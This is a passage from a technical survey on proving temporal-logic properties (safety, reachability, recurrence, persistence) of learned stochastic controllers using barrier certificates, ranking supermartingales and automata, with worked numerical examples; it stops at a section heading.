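# Verifying temporal logic specifications beyond safety for learned stochastic controllers

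## Learned controllers, temporal logic and barrier certificates, 2004 to 2007

Formal verification of a control system means proving, from a mathematical model, that the system meets a written specification in every case the model allows. A barrier certificate is a function used in such proofs. It assigns a number to each state of the system, low where the system starts and high where it must not go. If the dynamics never raise that number, the system cannot get from the low states to the high ones. Checking this takes only inequalities about a single step (or, in continuous time, about a derivative), so there is no need to compute the system's trajectories. *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates* (Prajna and Jadbabaie, 2004) introduced the method for systems without randomness. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates*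 (Prajna, Jadbabaie and Pappas, 2007) presented it together with a version for random systems, which gives an upper bound on the probability of reaching an unsafe state.

Safety requires only that a delivery robot never touch the stairs. The robot should also reach the door, keep returning to its charger, and eventually settle into its lane for good. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for such requirements on infinite runs. Since 2007, a line of research has tried to extend barrier certificates to cover these requirements, for noisy systems and, more recently, for learned controllers.

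### The closed loop

The model is a discrete-time stochastic system. At each step the system has a state x, typically a list of real numbers such as positions and velocities. A controller picks an input u, a random disturbance w arrives, and the next state is

x' = f(x, u, w).

The disturbances at different steps are independent and share one distribution. A policy π is a rule that maps each state to an input, u = π(x). In a learned policy the rule is usually a neural network whose weights a training algorithm has adjusted. Once training is over and the weights stay fixed, the policy is simply part of the dynamics, and what remains is the random process

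x' = f(x, π(x), w),

called the closed loop. A run of it is an infinite sequence of states x0, x1, x2 and so on. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, work with the common special case x' = F(x) + w, where F already contains the controller, whether a classical linear one or a neural network.

A very small system serves as the example from here on. Its state is a single number, with x' = x + u + w, and w is Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1. Suppose training has produced the policy u = −0.5x. The closed loop is then

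x' = 0.5x + w,

so each step halves the distance to zero and adds a fresh jolt. The system starts at x0 = 0.5, and the unsafe set is everything with |x| ≥ 1.

This controller is good by ordinary standards, and its formula is simple enough to show why. A network with a few thousand weights is too complex to check by inspection, and training does not supply a proof. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that produces most such policies, adjusts the weights to raise the average reward over the episodes it samples. The average can be high even if the controller occasionally fails badly. A crash that subtracts 100 points and happens once in ten thousand episodes lowers the average by only 0.01, which is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. Training also leaves the network unconstrained at states that no episode visited. Each episode is finite, whereas a requirement containing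 the word "never" applies indefinitely.

More testing helps only with the first of these problems, and slowly. A thousand episodes without a crash are still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a crash rate of three in a thousand. Long before neural controllers were common, Prajna (2005) pointed out in *Optimization-Based Methods for Nonlinear and Hybrid Systems Verification* that nobody can test every behaviour of a system with a continuous state, so simulation never gives an exact answer and may miss the bad behaviours altogether.

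### Writing down what the system should do

Temporal logic entered computer science as a way to reason about programs that are not supposed to stop. An operating system, for example, has no final answer to check, so correctness means something like "every request eventually gets a response". Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, observed that the prevailing notions of correctness reduced to two. Invariance means that something holds throughout the execution, and eventuality means that whenever one situation arises, another will follow.

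An LTL formula combines statements about the current state, such as "the robot is at the charger", using "and", "or", "not" and a few temporal operators. X p means that p holds at the next step. p U q ("p until q") means that q holds now or at some later step, and p holds at every step before then. F p means that p holds now or at some later step, and G p means that p holds now and at every later step. F p is short for "true until p", and G p is short for "not F not p". The two combinations that matter most in what follows are GF p and FG p. GF p means that at every step, p holds then or later, so p holds infinitely often. FG p means that p holds at every step from some point on.

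Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, sorted properties by how often something good must happen: always, at least once, infinitely often, or continuously from some point on. They call the second class "guarantee", but the control literature mostly calls it reachability.

| Class | Typical formula | Example | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run establish it? |
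|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G p | The robot never touches the stairs | Yes | No |
| Reachability | F p | It gets to the door at least once | No | Yes |
| Recurrence | GF p | It returns to the charger again and again | No | No |
| Persistence | FG p | From some time on it stays in its lane | No | No |
| Reactivity | GF p or FG q, and conjunctions of these | If orders keep coming, deliveries keep happening | No | No |

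The classes are nested. A safety property G p is also a recurrence property, because "p has held at every step so far" is true infinitely often exactly when p never fails. Pnueli's requirement that every request gets a response is also a recurrence property, because it means that no request is outstanding infinitely often. Reactivity is the largest class and contains everything LTL can express. Every LTL formula is equivalent to a finite conjunction of clauses "GF p or FG q", provided p and q may refer to the past as well as the present. A proof method that handles such conjunctions therefore handles all of LTL.

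The 55 specification patterns that Dwyer and colleagues collected in 1998 give some idea of how much of this range people use. Spot's *Exploring the temporal hierarchy of Manna & Pnueli*, a guide to a software library for temporal logic, classifies 37 of them as safety properties and 12 as recurrence properties, with the other six spread across the remaining classes. The patterns come from software rather than robotics, so the proportions are only indicative, but a method confined to safety would not cover about a third of them.

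### What a finite run can refute

The most useful division of these classes is between safety and liveness, informally "nothing bad happens" and "something good happens". *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) made the distinction exact, treating a property as a set of infinite runs. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. We can therefore use a finite log to show that a robot violated "never touches the stairs", but not that it violated "eventually reaches the door", since it might still get there later.

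Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the "until" requirement "reach the door without touching the stairs first" combines the safety property "no stairs before the door" with the liveness property "the door, eventually". Such requirements are called reach-avoid.

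Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. "Reach the door within 500 steps" is a safety property because a log of 500 steps without reaching the door is enough to show a violation. Results about finite horizons and results about unbounded time therefore often look alike but provide very different guarantees.

Safety and liveness also call for different proofs. As Manna and Pnueli explain, one proves safety by showing that some condition holds at the start and that each step preserves it, so by induction it always holds. Proving liveness requires an explicit measure of the remaining distance to the goal and an argument that it keeps shrinking. Barrier certificates extend the safety proof to systems with continuous states.

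### Barriers without noise

Prajna and Jadbabaie worked in continuous time, with a system ẋ = f(x, d) in which d is an unknown disturbance from a known set. Their certificate is a differentiable function B of the state such that

- B(x) ≤ 0 on the set of initial states,
- B(x) > 0 on the unsafe set,
- the derivative of B along the flow is never positive, whatever the disturbance does.

The certificate proves safety because B starts at or below zero and cannot increase, so the system never enters the unsafe set, where B is positive. Geometrically, the surface B = 0 separates the unsafe set from every trajectory that starts in the initial set.

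An example in Prajna's thesis shows the advantage of barrier certificates over tracking trajectories. The system has two state variables, with ẋ1 = x2 and ẋ2 = −x1 + x1³/3 − x2. It starts anywhere in a disc of radius 0.5 around (1.5, 0) and must avoid a disc of radius 0.4 around (−1, −1). The starting disc contains an unstable equilibrium at (√3, 0), and trajectories that start close enough to it can stay nearby for any length of time. Computing the reachable states over a finite time therefore can't prove that every trajectory avoids the unsafe disc forever. A polynomial of degree four that satisfies the three conditions does prove this.

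To find such a polynomial, Prajna and Jadbabaie used the convexity of the three conditions, which means that any weighted average of two functions satisfying them also satisfies them. When the dynamics and the sets are described by polynomials, one can replace each requirement that a polynomial be nonnegative with the stronger requirement that it be a sum of squares. A standard convex solver then searches for the coefficients. For fixed degrees, the amount of computation grows polynomially with the number of state variables.

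The 2004 paper also gives a weaker set of conditions, which require the derivative of B to be nonpositive only where B = 0, the surface a trajectory would have to cross to become unsafe. As printed, these conditions are not quite sound. Prajna's thesis gives a counterexample a year later, in which ẋ = 1, the initial states are x ≤ −1, the unsafe states are x ≥ 1, and B = x³. The derivative of B is zero at x = 0, the only point where B = 0, so every condition holds, but the system still reaches the unsafe set. The fix, which the convex version does not need, is to require that the gradient of B not vanish on the surface B = 0 and that the dynamics be reasonably smooth (locally Lipschitz).

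### Supermartingales and Ville's inequality

Worst-case analysis tends to be uninformative when disturbances are random. As Prajna notes, the noise usually has no hard limit, so some possible sequence of disturbances drives almost any system into the unsafe set. It is more useful to ask how likely this is. *Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* (2004), the first paper on the random case, addresses this question by requiring only that the certificate never increase on average, rather than that it never increase at all.

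Write V for the certificate. The post-expectation of V at a state x is the expected value of V at the next state, E[V(x') | x]. A random sequence is a supermartingale if its expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value. The standard picture is a gambler's fortune in a game that is fair or worse. Suppose then that

- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere,
- V(x) ≥ 1 on the unsafe set,
- E[V(x') | x] ≤ V(x) at every state outside the unsafe set.

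Then the probability that the system ever enters the unsafe set is at most V(x0).

The argument uses a version of the process that is frozen when it first enters the unsafe set. The expected value of V along this frozen process cannot rise, because the third condition rules out an increase before the freeze and the state does not change afterwards. The expected value of V after any number of steps T is therefore at most V(x0). At that point, V is at least 1 on runs that have entered the unsafe set, by the second condition, and at least 0 on all other runs, by the first. The expected value is therefore at least the probability of having entered the unsafe set within T steps, so that probability is at most V(x0). Since the bound does not depend on T, it holds for all time.

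This is a case of Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939. The probability that a nonnegative supermartingale ever reaches a level λ is at most its starting value divided by λ. For example, a gambler who starts with 25 cents in a fair game and cannot borrow has at most one chance in four of ever holding a dollar. Betting everything on a fair coin twice in a row achieves exactly that probability, so no smaller bound is possible without further information. Ramdas (2018), in *Proof of Ville's inequality*, identifies one reason the bound can exceed the true probability. In discrete time, the process usually jumps past the level instead of landing on it, and the true probability is smaller by the average size of the overshoot.

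The bound can work well over unbounded time. Suppose the gap g between two vehicles starts at five metres and grows by one metre per step on average, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation one metre. The vehicles collide if g falls to zero or below. The function V(g) = exp(−2g) is at least 1 whenever they collide, and under the Gaussian noise its expected value after one step equals its current value. The probability that the vehicles ever collide is therefore at most exp(−10), about 1 in 22,000.

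Prajna's own theorem is for continuous time, where an expression in the first and second derivatives of V replaces the post-expectation. It also bounds V by a number γ over a whole set of initial states, so γ is the probability bound for all of them, and a solver can minimise γ while it searches for V. Prajna stops the process when it leaves a chosen bounded region, so a run that leaves without entering the unsafe set counts as never having reached it, even if the run would have returned to the region later.

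### A bound that expires

For the running example the natural certificate is V(x) = x². It is nonnegative, and it is at least 1 exactly on the unsafe set. Its post-expectation is

E[(0.5x + w)²] = 0.25x² + 0.01,

where 0.01 is the variance of the noise. Over most of the safe region this is far below x². Near the centre it is not: when |x| is below about 0.115, the noise adds more than the halving removes, and V rises on average. The third condition fails, and with it the bound for all time.

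The failure is typical. *Verification of Switched Stochastic Systems via Barrier Certificates* (2021) notes that a supermartingale certificate presupposes a form of stochastic stability and need not exist. The usual remedy is to let V grow, but slowly. Suppose the post-expectation is at most V(x) + c at every state outside the unsafe set, for some constant c ≥ 0. (The literature calls such a process a c-martingale.) The freezing argument goes through as before, except that the expected value may now climb by c at each step, and the conclusion is that the probability of entering the unsafe set within T steps is at most

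V(x0) + cT.

*Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (2025) traces the technique to Kushner (1967) and credits Steinhardt and Tedrake (2012) with bringing it to barrier certificates.

In the running example, the expected increase in V per step is 0.01 − 0.75x², which is at most 0.01. Starting from x0 = 0.5, the probability of reaching |x| ≥ 1 within T steps is therefore at most 0.25 + 0.01T. This bound is 0.35 for ten steps, but it reaches 1 at 75 steps and is trivial from then on.

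These figures are correct but extremely pessimistic. The actual probability of an exit within ten steps is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and nearly all of it comes from the first step, when the state is still some way from zero. The figures are pessimistic partly because of the choice of V and partly because the calculation assumes the worst-case growth of 0.01 at every step, although V is falling at most states. Either can be improved. With V = x⁴, the same calculation gives an expected growth of at most 0.00036 per step and a starting value of 0.0625.

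The safety bound improves if the allowed growth in V depends on how close V already is to 1. *On the Construction of Barrier Certificates* (Chen, Li and Yin, 2025) reviews an established bound of this kind. In the running example, it requires the post-expectation of V = x² to be at most 0.99V + 0.01. The safety margin 1 − V then keeps at least 99 per cent of its value per step on average, so the system stays safe for T steps with probability at least 0.75 × 0.99^T, which falls as T grows but stays positive.

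| Bound on the chance of an exit | Within 10 steps | Within 75 steps |
|---|---|---|
| V = x², constant growth | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| V = x², growth tied to the margin | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| V = x⁴, constant growth | 0.066 | 0.09 |
| Actual probability (approximate) | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The probability of failure can be computed exactly by working backwards from the final step. With no steps left, it is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere. For each additional step, the method averages the previous function over the possible next states. Chen and colleagues show that the established barrier bounds are upper bounds on this recursion at every stage. However, the recursion needs a value at every point of the state space, and a sufficiently fine grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A barrier certificate gives an upper bound instead of the exact probability, using a function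 that can be written down and checked.

How much is lost in the trade depends heavily on the family of functions searched for V. Mathiesen and colleagues used a neural network for V and verified the conditions by computing guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the network over small cells of the state space. On a model of vehicle dynamics, they certified a safety probability of 87 per cent over a finite horizon, using three hidden layers of 128 neurons. Sum-of-squares polynomials either certified 0 per cent on the same model or exhausted the available computing resources.

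### Why "always safe" can have probability zero

No choice of V can prove the running example safe over unbounded time, because the claim is false. From x = 0, the system leaves the safe interval on the next step if the noise term is at least ten standard deviations from its mean, which has probability about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. From every other safe state, the chance of leaving is at least as large. The probability of staying safe for N steps is therefore at most (1 − 1.5 × 10⁻²³)^N, which tends to zero as N grows. The system eventually leaves the safe interval with probability one, so G(|x| < 1), "always safe", has probability zero.

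It follows that any V meeting the three conditions for unbounded time must have V(x0) ≥ 1. Ville's inequality would otherwise prove something untrue.

Once the process has settled, its state has a standard deviation of about 0.115, and an exit happens on average once in roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ steps, or nearly seven million years at a thousand steps per second. The certainty of exit also depends on the tails of the Gaussian distribution. Truncating the noise at five standard deviations, so that |w| ≤ 0.5, makes the system certain to stay safe forever, because from any state with |x| < 1 the next state satisfies |x'| < 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The truncation removes only noise values that occur about once in 1.7 million steps, but it changes the probability of "always safe" from zero to one.

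Mathiesen and colleagues use this phenomenon to justify their restriction to finite horizons, but they overstate it when they remark that under unbounded noise the probability of entering any unsafe region over unbounded time is trivially 1. The remark holds when the safe region is bounded and the noise is Gaussian, because the chance of leaving at each step then stays above a fixed positive value. It fails for the two vehicles, where the noise is also unbounded but the risk at each step shrinks fast enough to keep the total below 1 in 22,000. Controllers that hold a system near a set point are more common, though, and for them a specification over unbounded time has to tolerate rare excursions, as "return to the centre infinitely often" does, unlike "never leave".

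### A certificate for standing still

A barrier certificate covers only one kind of failure, even when its bound is excellent. Manna and Pnueli recall a classic mistake from concurrent programming. A designer specifies that two processes must never be in their critical sections (the code that uses a shared resource) at the same time, but forgets to require that a process waiting to enter eventually gets in. A program in which no process ever enters its critical section meets this specification.

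The equivalent example in control is a robot with its brakes on, whose next state always equals its current state (x' = x). The function V that is 1 on the unsafe set and 0 everywhere else satisfies all three conditions, so the probability of reaching the unsafe set from any safe starting point is zero. But the robot also never reaches the door, because it never moves.

If u = 0 replaces the learned policy in the running example, then x' = x + w and the state drifts at random. The post-expectation of x² is now x² + 0.01, so the growth constant is still 0.01 and the bound is still 0.25 + 0.01T, or 0.35 after ten steps, the same as for the policy that steers towards zero. But the drifting system leaves the safe interval within ten steps about 8 per cent of the time, a risk twelve orders of magnitude higher than under the learned policy. The x² certificate with constant growth only limits how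 fast V may rise on average, so the bound does not reflect the learned controller's pull towards the centre. Proving that a system reaches a target requires a ranking supermartingale, a function whose expected value falls by at least a fixed amount at every step outside the target.

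## Certificates for reaching a target and returning to it, 2007 to 2016

For systems without noise, conditions of this kind date from 2007, when Prajna and Rantzer's *Convex programs for temporal verification of nonlinear dynamical systems* extended the convex search for barrier certificates to claims about reaching a target. The paper distinguishes reachability, which means that at least one trajectory leads from the initial set to the target, from eventuality, which means that every trajectory from the initial set does. F p requires a controller to satisfy eventuality.

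A proof of eventuality can use a function V whose derivative along trajectories is at most −ε throughout a bounded region outside the target. If a trajectory stayed in the region for a time t, V would fall by at least εt, so it would eventually drop below its minimum on the region, which is impossible. A barrier condition prevents the trajectory from leaving the region without reaching the target by requiring V to be higher along the region's edge than at any initial state.

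To prove the other claim, that some trajectory reaches the target, Prajna and Rantzer drew on the linear programme for shortest paths in a graph. If no path joins the start node to the goal, the nodes can be numbered so that the goal's number exceeds the start's but no edge leads to a higher number. This numbering is a discrete barrier certificate, and it cannot exist if there is a path. A path can be treated as one unit of flow from start to goal. The continuous counterpart of this flow is a density function, which a convex solver can search for much as it searches for a barrier.

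### Falling on average

It is enough for V to fall on average, since noise prevents it from falling at every step. Verification researchers took up this idea in work on probabilistic programs, which are programs that draw random numbers. In *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales*, Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013) asked when a loop in such a program is certain to stop, which is equivalent to asking when a random process is certain to reach a target.

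One of their examples is a race between a tortoise and a hare. The tortoise starts 30 units ahead and moves one unit per round. In each round the hare tosses a coin, and on heads it jumps a random distance, uniform between 0 and 10. The loop runs until the hare is in front. It might never stop, because the coin could come up tails forever. On average, though, the tortoise adds 1 to its lead and the hare removes 2.5, so the lead shrinks by 1.5 per round.

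A ranking supermartingale for a target set is a function V such that, for some ε > 0,

- V(x) ≥ 0 everywhere,
- E[V(x') | x] ≤ V(x) − ε at every state outside the target.

If such a V exists, the process reaches the target with probability one from every starting state x0, and the expected number of steps is at most V(x0)/ε.

For the proof, freeze the process when it first reaches the target, and let T be the number of steps this takes. At each step the expected value of V falls by at least ε times the probability that the process has not yet arrived. Adding up the first n steps gives

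0 ≤ E[V after n steps] ≤ V(x0) − ε E[min(T, n)].

So E[min(T, n)] is at most V(x0)/ε for every n. Letting n go to infinity gives E[T] ≤ V(x0)/ε. Since the waiting time T has a finite average, it is finite with probability one.

In the race, the hare can be at most 9 units ahead when the loop stops, so V, the tortoise's lead plus 9, is never negative. V starts at 39 and falls by 1.5 per round on average, so the expected length of the race is at most 26 rounds. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan prove only that the process reaches its target, and they use a different argument. Until the process arrives, V + εn, where n counts the steps so far, is a supermartingale with a lower bound, so it must converge. If the process never arrived, V + εn could not converge, because n would keep growing while V could not fall below its bound.

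The proof uses nonnegativity at the left-hand end of the inequality, and the result fails without it. For example, suppose a robot drives away from the door at one metre per step, so that x' = x + 1, with the door at x ≤ 0. The function V(x) = −x falls by 1 at every step, but a robot that starts at x = 1 never reaches the door. Any fixed lower bound works in place of zero, because one can add a constant to V. The 2013 definition therefore requires only V ≥ −K.

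Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan find V automatically by starting from a linear expression with unknown coefficients, such as c1·h + c2·t for the positions of hare and tortoise. The condition must hold at infinitely many states, but Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, reduces it to finitely many inequalities on the coefficients. In the race, the expression does not rise on average if c2 + 2.5·c1 ≤ 0. Only the means of the random draws matter, so the method works for many distributions.

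Their tool took under 0.1 seconds on each of eleven small models. One modeled a roulette player who starts with 10 dollars and keeps betting while holding at least 10. The player's money is a ranking supermartingale (the paper prints it with a stray minus sign). It falls by an average of 15/74 of a dollar per round, about 20 cents, so the game lasts fewer than 50 rounds on average. Linear expressions are too crude for most control problems, and the tool found nothing useful for an inverted pendulum with random disturbances, a standard control benchmark.

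The underlying mathematics is older than program verification. Control theorists prove that a noiseless system is stable with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that decreases along every trajectory. In 1953 Foster, who was studying queues, gave an averaged version for random processes with countably many states. The process returns to a finite set in finite expected time if some nonnegative function falls on average by at least a fixed ε > 0 per step outside the set and has a finite expected next value inside it. Meyn and Tweedie (1992), in *Stability of Markovian Processes I*, generalised these Foster–Lyapunov criteria to much wider state spaces, again by bounding the time the process takes to enter a suitable set. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan present their ranking function as a generalisation of Foster's theorem, and their main addition is an automatic search for such functions.

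In the running example, x' = 0.5x + w, let the target be |x| ≤ 0.2 and take V = x² again, with its expected change of 0.01 − 0.75x² per step. Outside the target, x² is more than 0.04, so V falls by at least 0.02 per step on average. From x0 = 0.5, where V is 0.25, the system reaches the target with probability one, in at most 0.25/0.02 = 12.5 steps on average. The true average is about two steps. The bound is loose because, like the safety bounds, it uses the worst case at every step, here a fall of 0.02, although the expected fall at x = 0.5 is almost 0.18.

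This proof fails for the drifting system, in which u = 0 replaces the policy, because x² then rises on average at every state. The safety bound with constant growth still holds for that system.

### Certain arrival with no finite average

The drifting system has no ranking supermartingale, so choosing a different V would not make the proof work. The system still reaches |x| ≤ 0.2 with probability one, because a random walk on a line with no average drift always comes back. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan illustrate the problem with the symmetric random walk on the integers. The walk starts at 10 and adds or subtracts 1 according to a fair coin flip, and the target is zero.

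The walk reaches zero with probability 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it reaches a level N before zero is at most 10/N. It also cannot stay between zero and N forever, because a long enough streak of subtractions eventually occurs. It therefore reaches zero with probability at least 1 − 10/N for every N.

The expected time is nevertheless infinite. Let t be the expected time to get from any level to the level just below. The first toss takes one step. With probability ½ the walk reaches the lower level, and with probability ½ it ends up two levels above it, with an expected 2t steps remaining. So t = 1 + ½ · 2t = 1 + t, which no finite number satisfies. A ranking supermartingale would give a finite bound V(10)/ε on the expected time, so none exists.

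A slight downward bias restores the certificate. If the walk goes up with probability 0.5 − δ, then V(x) = x falls by 2δ per step on average, and the expected time to reach 0 from 10 is 5/δ. That is 500 steps for δ = 0.01 and 5,000 for δ = 0.001.

The loss is arguably small for a controller, since a robot that is sure to reach the door but takes infinitely long on average is not much use. The loss matters more for theory, and later rules, including those in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) and *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (2026), cover such cases.

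### Returning forever

A robot that must keep going back to its charger needs a proof that does not end at the first visit. Chakarov, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2016), in *Deductive Proofs of Almost Sure Persistence and Recurrence Properties*, gave a rule for this. As before, V is nonnegative and falls by at least ε on average outside the target. Inside the target it may rise, but by at most some constant M on average:

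E[V(x') | x] ≤ V(x) + M at every state in the target.

The process then visits the target infinitely often with probability one. Whenever it leaves, it lands at a state where V is finite, and the ranking argument shows that it returns. This argument does not use M, but M limits the share of time the process spends outside the target. On average, V rises by at most M for each step inside the target and falls by at least ε for each step outside. Since V cannot become negative, the long-run fraction of time spent in the target is at least ε/(ε + M) on average.

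For the running example, ε is 0.02. Inside the target, the expected rise in V = x² is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.01, so M is 0.01. The system returns to |x| ≤ 0.2 infinitely often, although its probability of being "always safe" is zero. The bound guarantees that it spends at least two thirds of its time in the target, and the true share is about 92 per cent. From any state in the target, the expected value of V at the next step is at most 0.02, so the next visit comes within two steps on average.

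The drifting system with u = 0 also revisits the target infinitely often, but its absences have infinite expected length and the share of time it spends in the target tends to zero. A guarantee of infinitely many visits is therefore weak unless it also bounds how often they occur.

### Staying for good

For persistence, Chakarov and colleagues keep the first two conditions and require M to be zero in the third, so V may not rise on average inside the target. The expected value of V then never increases, and it falls by at least ε for every step the process spends outside the target. The expected number of such steps over the infinite run is therefore at most V(x0)/ε. A process that spends only finitely many steps outside the target must eventually enter it and stay.

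| Property | V outside the target | V inside the target | Bound that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Falls by at least ε | No condition | At most V(x0)/ε expected steps to the first visit |
| Recurrence | Falls by at least ε | Rises by at most M | Long-run share of time inside at least ε/(ε + M) |
| Persistence | Falls by at least ε | Does not rise | At most V(x0)/ε expected steps outside, in total |

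Chakarov and colleagues also give a geometric version of the persistence rule. Outside the target, V must be at least some constant c > 0, and its expected next value must be at most αV for a fixed α below 1. Any such V also satisfies the additive rule, because its expected decrease at each step outside the target is at least (1 − α)c.

Persistence is harder to prove because it depends on what the noise does after the state has reached the target. In the running example, Gaussian noise carries the state out of |x| ≤ 0.2 with probability at least 4.5 per cent at every step, even from the centre. By the same reasoning as for "always safe", the probability that the state eventually stays there forever is zero.

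If the noise w is instead +0.1 or −0.1 with equal probability, its mean and variance are the same as in the Gaussian case, and so is every calculation with x² above. If |x| ≤ 0.2, the next state satisfies |x'| ≤ 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the system never leaves the target once it enters. It also reaches the target with probability one, after two steps on average from x0 = 0.5, so persistence holds.

The function x² still does not prove it, because at x = 0 its value is 0 and its expected next value is 0.01, which violates the condition inside the target. Setting V to 0 on the target and leaving it at x² elsewhere fixes this. V then stays at 0 inside the target and still falls by at least 0.02 outside it.

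Chakarov and colleagues run into this difficulty in their main example, a heating controller for two adjacent rooms with an outdoor temperature of 6 °C. The certificate is the squared distance of the two temperatures from 18.3 and 18.8 °C. With uniform noise of at most 0.01 °C, they report that this function does not rise on average anywhere in the range they study, and conclude that the temperatures settle into a narrow band. But the function is zero at exactly 18.3 and 18.8 °C, and any noise makes its expected next value positive, so the condition fails there by a tiny amount. The conclusion may well be right, but a proof would need a flattened certificate like the one above.

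With stronger, Gaussian noise, they claim only recurrence, for a band of 16.9 to 19.6 °C in one room and 17.3 to 20.2 °C in the other. The constants are ε = 0.00006 and M = 0.25, which guarantee that the system spends about one step in 4,000 in the band. The proof covers only temperatures between 6 and 33 °C, and Gaussian noise will eventually carry the system out of any bounded range. A complete argument needs a supporting invariant, a region that the process never leaves and on which the conditions hold.

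Other examples in the paper suit the rule better. In one, a number x between 0 and 1 moves to x² or to 2x − x² with equal probability. The function V = x(1 − x) falls by V² on average and is zero at 0 and 1, where x stops changing. Chakarov and colleagues use it to show that x eventually stays within 0.05 of an endpoint. Starting from 0.5, x spends an average of at most 111 steps between 0.05 and 0.95.

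Persistence can also hold under unbounded noise. In the safety example, if we ignore collisions, V(g) = exp(−g) is multiplied by about 0.61 per step on average, where g is the growing gap between the two vehicles. By the geometric rule, the gap eventually stays above any given distance, such as five metres, permanently.

Nonnegativity matters here too, as the paper's MOONWALK example shows. The state is zero or a negative integer. From zero, the process moves to −1. From any other state −n, it jumps back to zero with probability 0.5/(n + 1) and otherwise moves one step down. The jumps become rarer as the state falls, but because the sum of 1/(n + 1) over all n is infinite, the process still returns to zero infinitely often with probability one. Yet the state falls by at least 0.5 on average at every step, so without the nonnegativity requirement, V(x) = x would wrongly show that the process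 eventually stays below any given level.

Chakarov and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that V change by at most a fixed amount in each step, so they don't need V to be nonnegative. This bound is sufficient but not necessary. If the probability of a jump is 0.5/(n + 1)², the jump probabilities have a finite sum and the process eventually stays below any given level, even though the jumps are just as long.

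*Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) splits the proof of persistence into two parts, combining a ranking supermartingale with a "repulsing" one, whose expected decrease pushes the process away from a set. The ranking part brings the process back to a place well inside the target. From there, the repulsing part guarantees at least a fixed positive probability that the process never leaves again. Because the process returns after every exit and has at least this probability of staying each time, it eventually stays in the target with probability one. A full LTL specification can join recurrence and persistence by "or", with neither holding on its own in every run, and that case was not handled until the Streett supermartingales of the 2020s.

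## Splitting a temporal formula into barrier problems, 2016 to 2024

Whether a robot has met the requirement "visit a, then b, and never c" depends on where it has been as well as where it is now. Barriers and ranking supermartingales are functions of the present state, so using them to check such a requirement also takes a record of the past. This record usually comes from translating the formula into a finite automaton, a technique borrowed from software verification.

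An automaton has finitely many states and rules for moving between them. At each step it reads a label, here the name of the region the system is in, and moves accordingly. In LTL the requirement is F(a and F b) and G(not c). If the three regions do not overlap, three automaton states are enough:

| Automaton state | Reads a | Reads b | Reads c | Reads nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: waiting for a | 1 | 0 | stop | 0 |
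| 1: waiting for b | 1 | 2 | stop | 1 |
| 2: both visited | 2 | 2 | stop | 2 |

"Stop" means that no move exists and the automaton rejects the run. This is a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it visits an accepting state, here state 2, infinitely often. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, although the number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the formula. The automaton may also be nondeterministic, with several possible moves for the same label. It then accepts a run if at least one choice of moves visits an accepting state infinitely often.

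The product system runs the closed loop and the automaton side by side, so its state is a pair (x, q). In each step, x moves to x' as in the closed loop, and q moves according to the label of x. If a robot crosses an empty corridor, region a, another corridor and then region b, the automaton passes through 0, 0, 1, 1, 2. Since q stores the relevant history, we can check the order of visits by checking which pairs (x, q) the product reaches or revisits.

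### Cutting paths in a system without noise

In *Automata Theory Meets Barrier Certificates* (2014; journal version 2016), Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Lamperski used the automaton to reduce LTL verification to ordinary barrier problems. They first negate the formula. The automaton for the negation accepts exactly the runs that violate the specification, so the system is correct if the automaton accepts none of the system's runs.

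An accepted run has to reach an accepting state and then keep returning to it. To rule out accepted runs, it is enough to block, for each accepting state, either every path that leads to it or every cycle that returns to it. Loops make the number of paths infinite, but only finitely many paths use no edge twice, and blocking these also blocks the rest.

The method cuts each path into pieces of three consecutive automaton states joined by two edges. The label on the first edge gives the region Y0 where the piece starts, and the label on the second gives the region Y1 where it ends. If the middle state has a self-loop, the system may spend any length of time in between, but only in the regions given by the loop's label. Y is the union of Y0, Y1 and any regions given by the loop. A barrier with Y0 as its initial set and Y1 as its unsafe set proves that no trajectory gets from Y0 to Y1 without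 leaving Y, and its conditions need to hold only within Y. One such barrier blocks a whole path, because a run cannot complete the path without that piece.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues work in continuous time, where "next" has no clear meaning, so they leave that operator out of the logic. If the middle state of a piece has no loop and its two regions do not touch, the piece needs no barrier, because a continuous trajectory cannot jump from one region to the other.

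Their example uses the two-variable system from Prajna's thesis and four discs in the plane. A trajectory that has visited disc 2 must never reach disc 3, and one that starts in disc 0 must pass through disc 1 before it enters disc 2. The automaton for the negated specification has three paths to its single accepting state, and two barriers block all three. One of them, a polynomial of degree ten, shows that no trajectory goes from disc 0 to disc 2 without passing through disc 1.

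### Multiplying and adding probabilities

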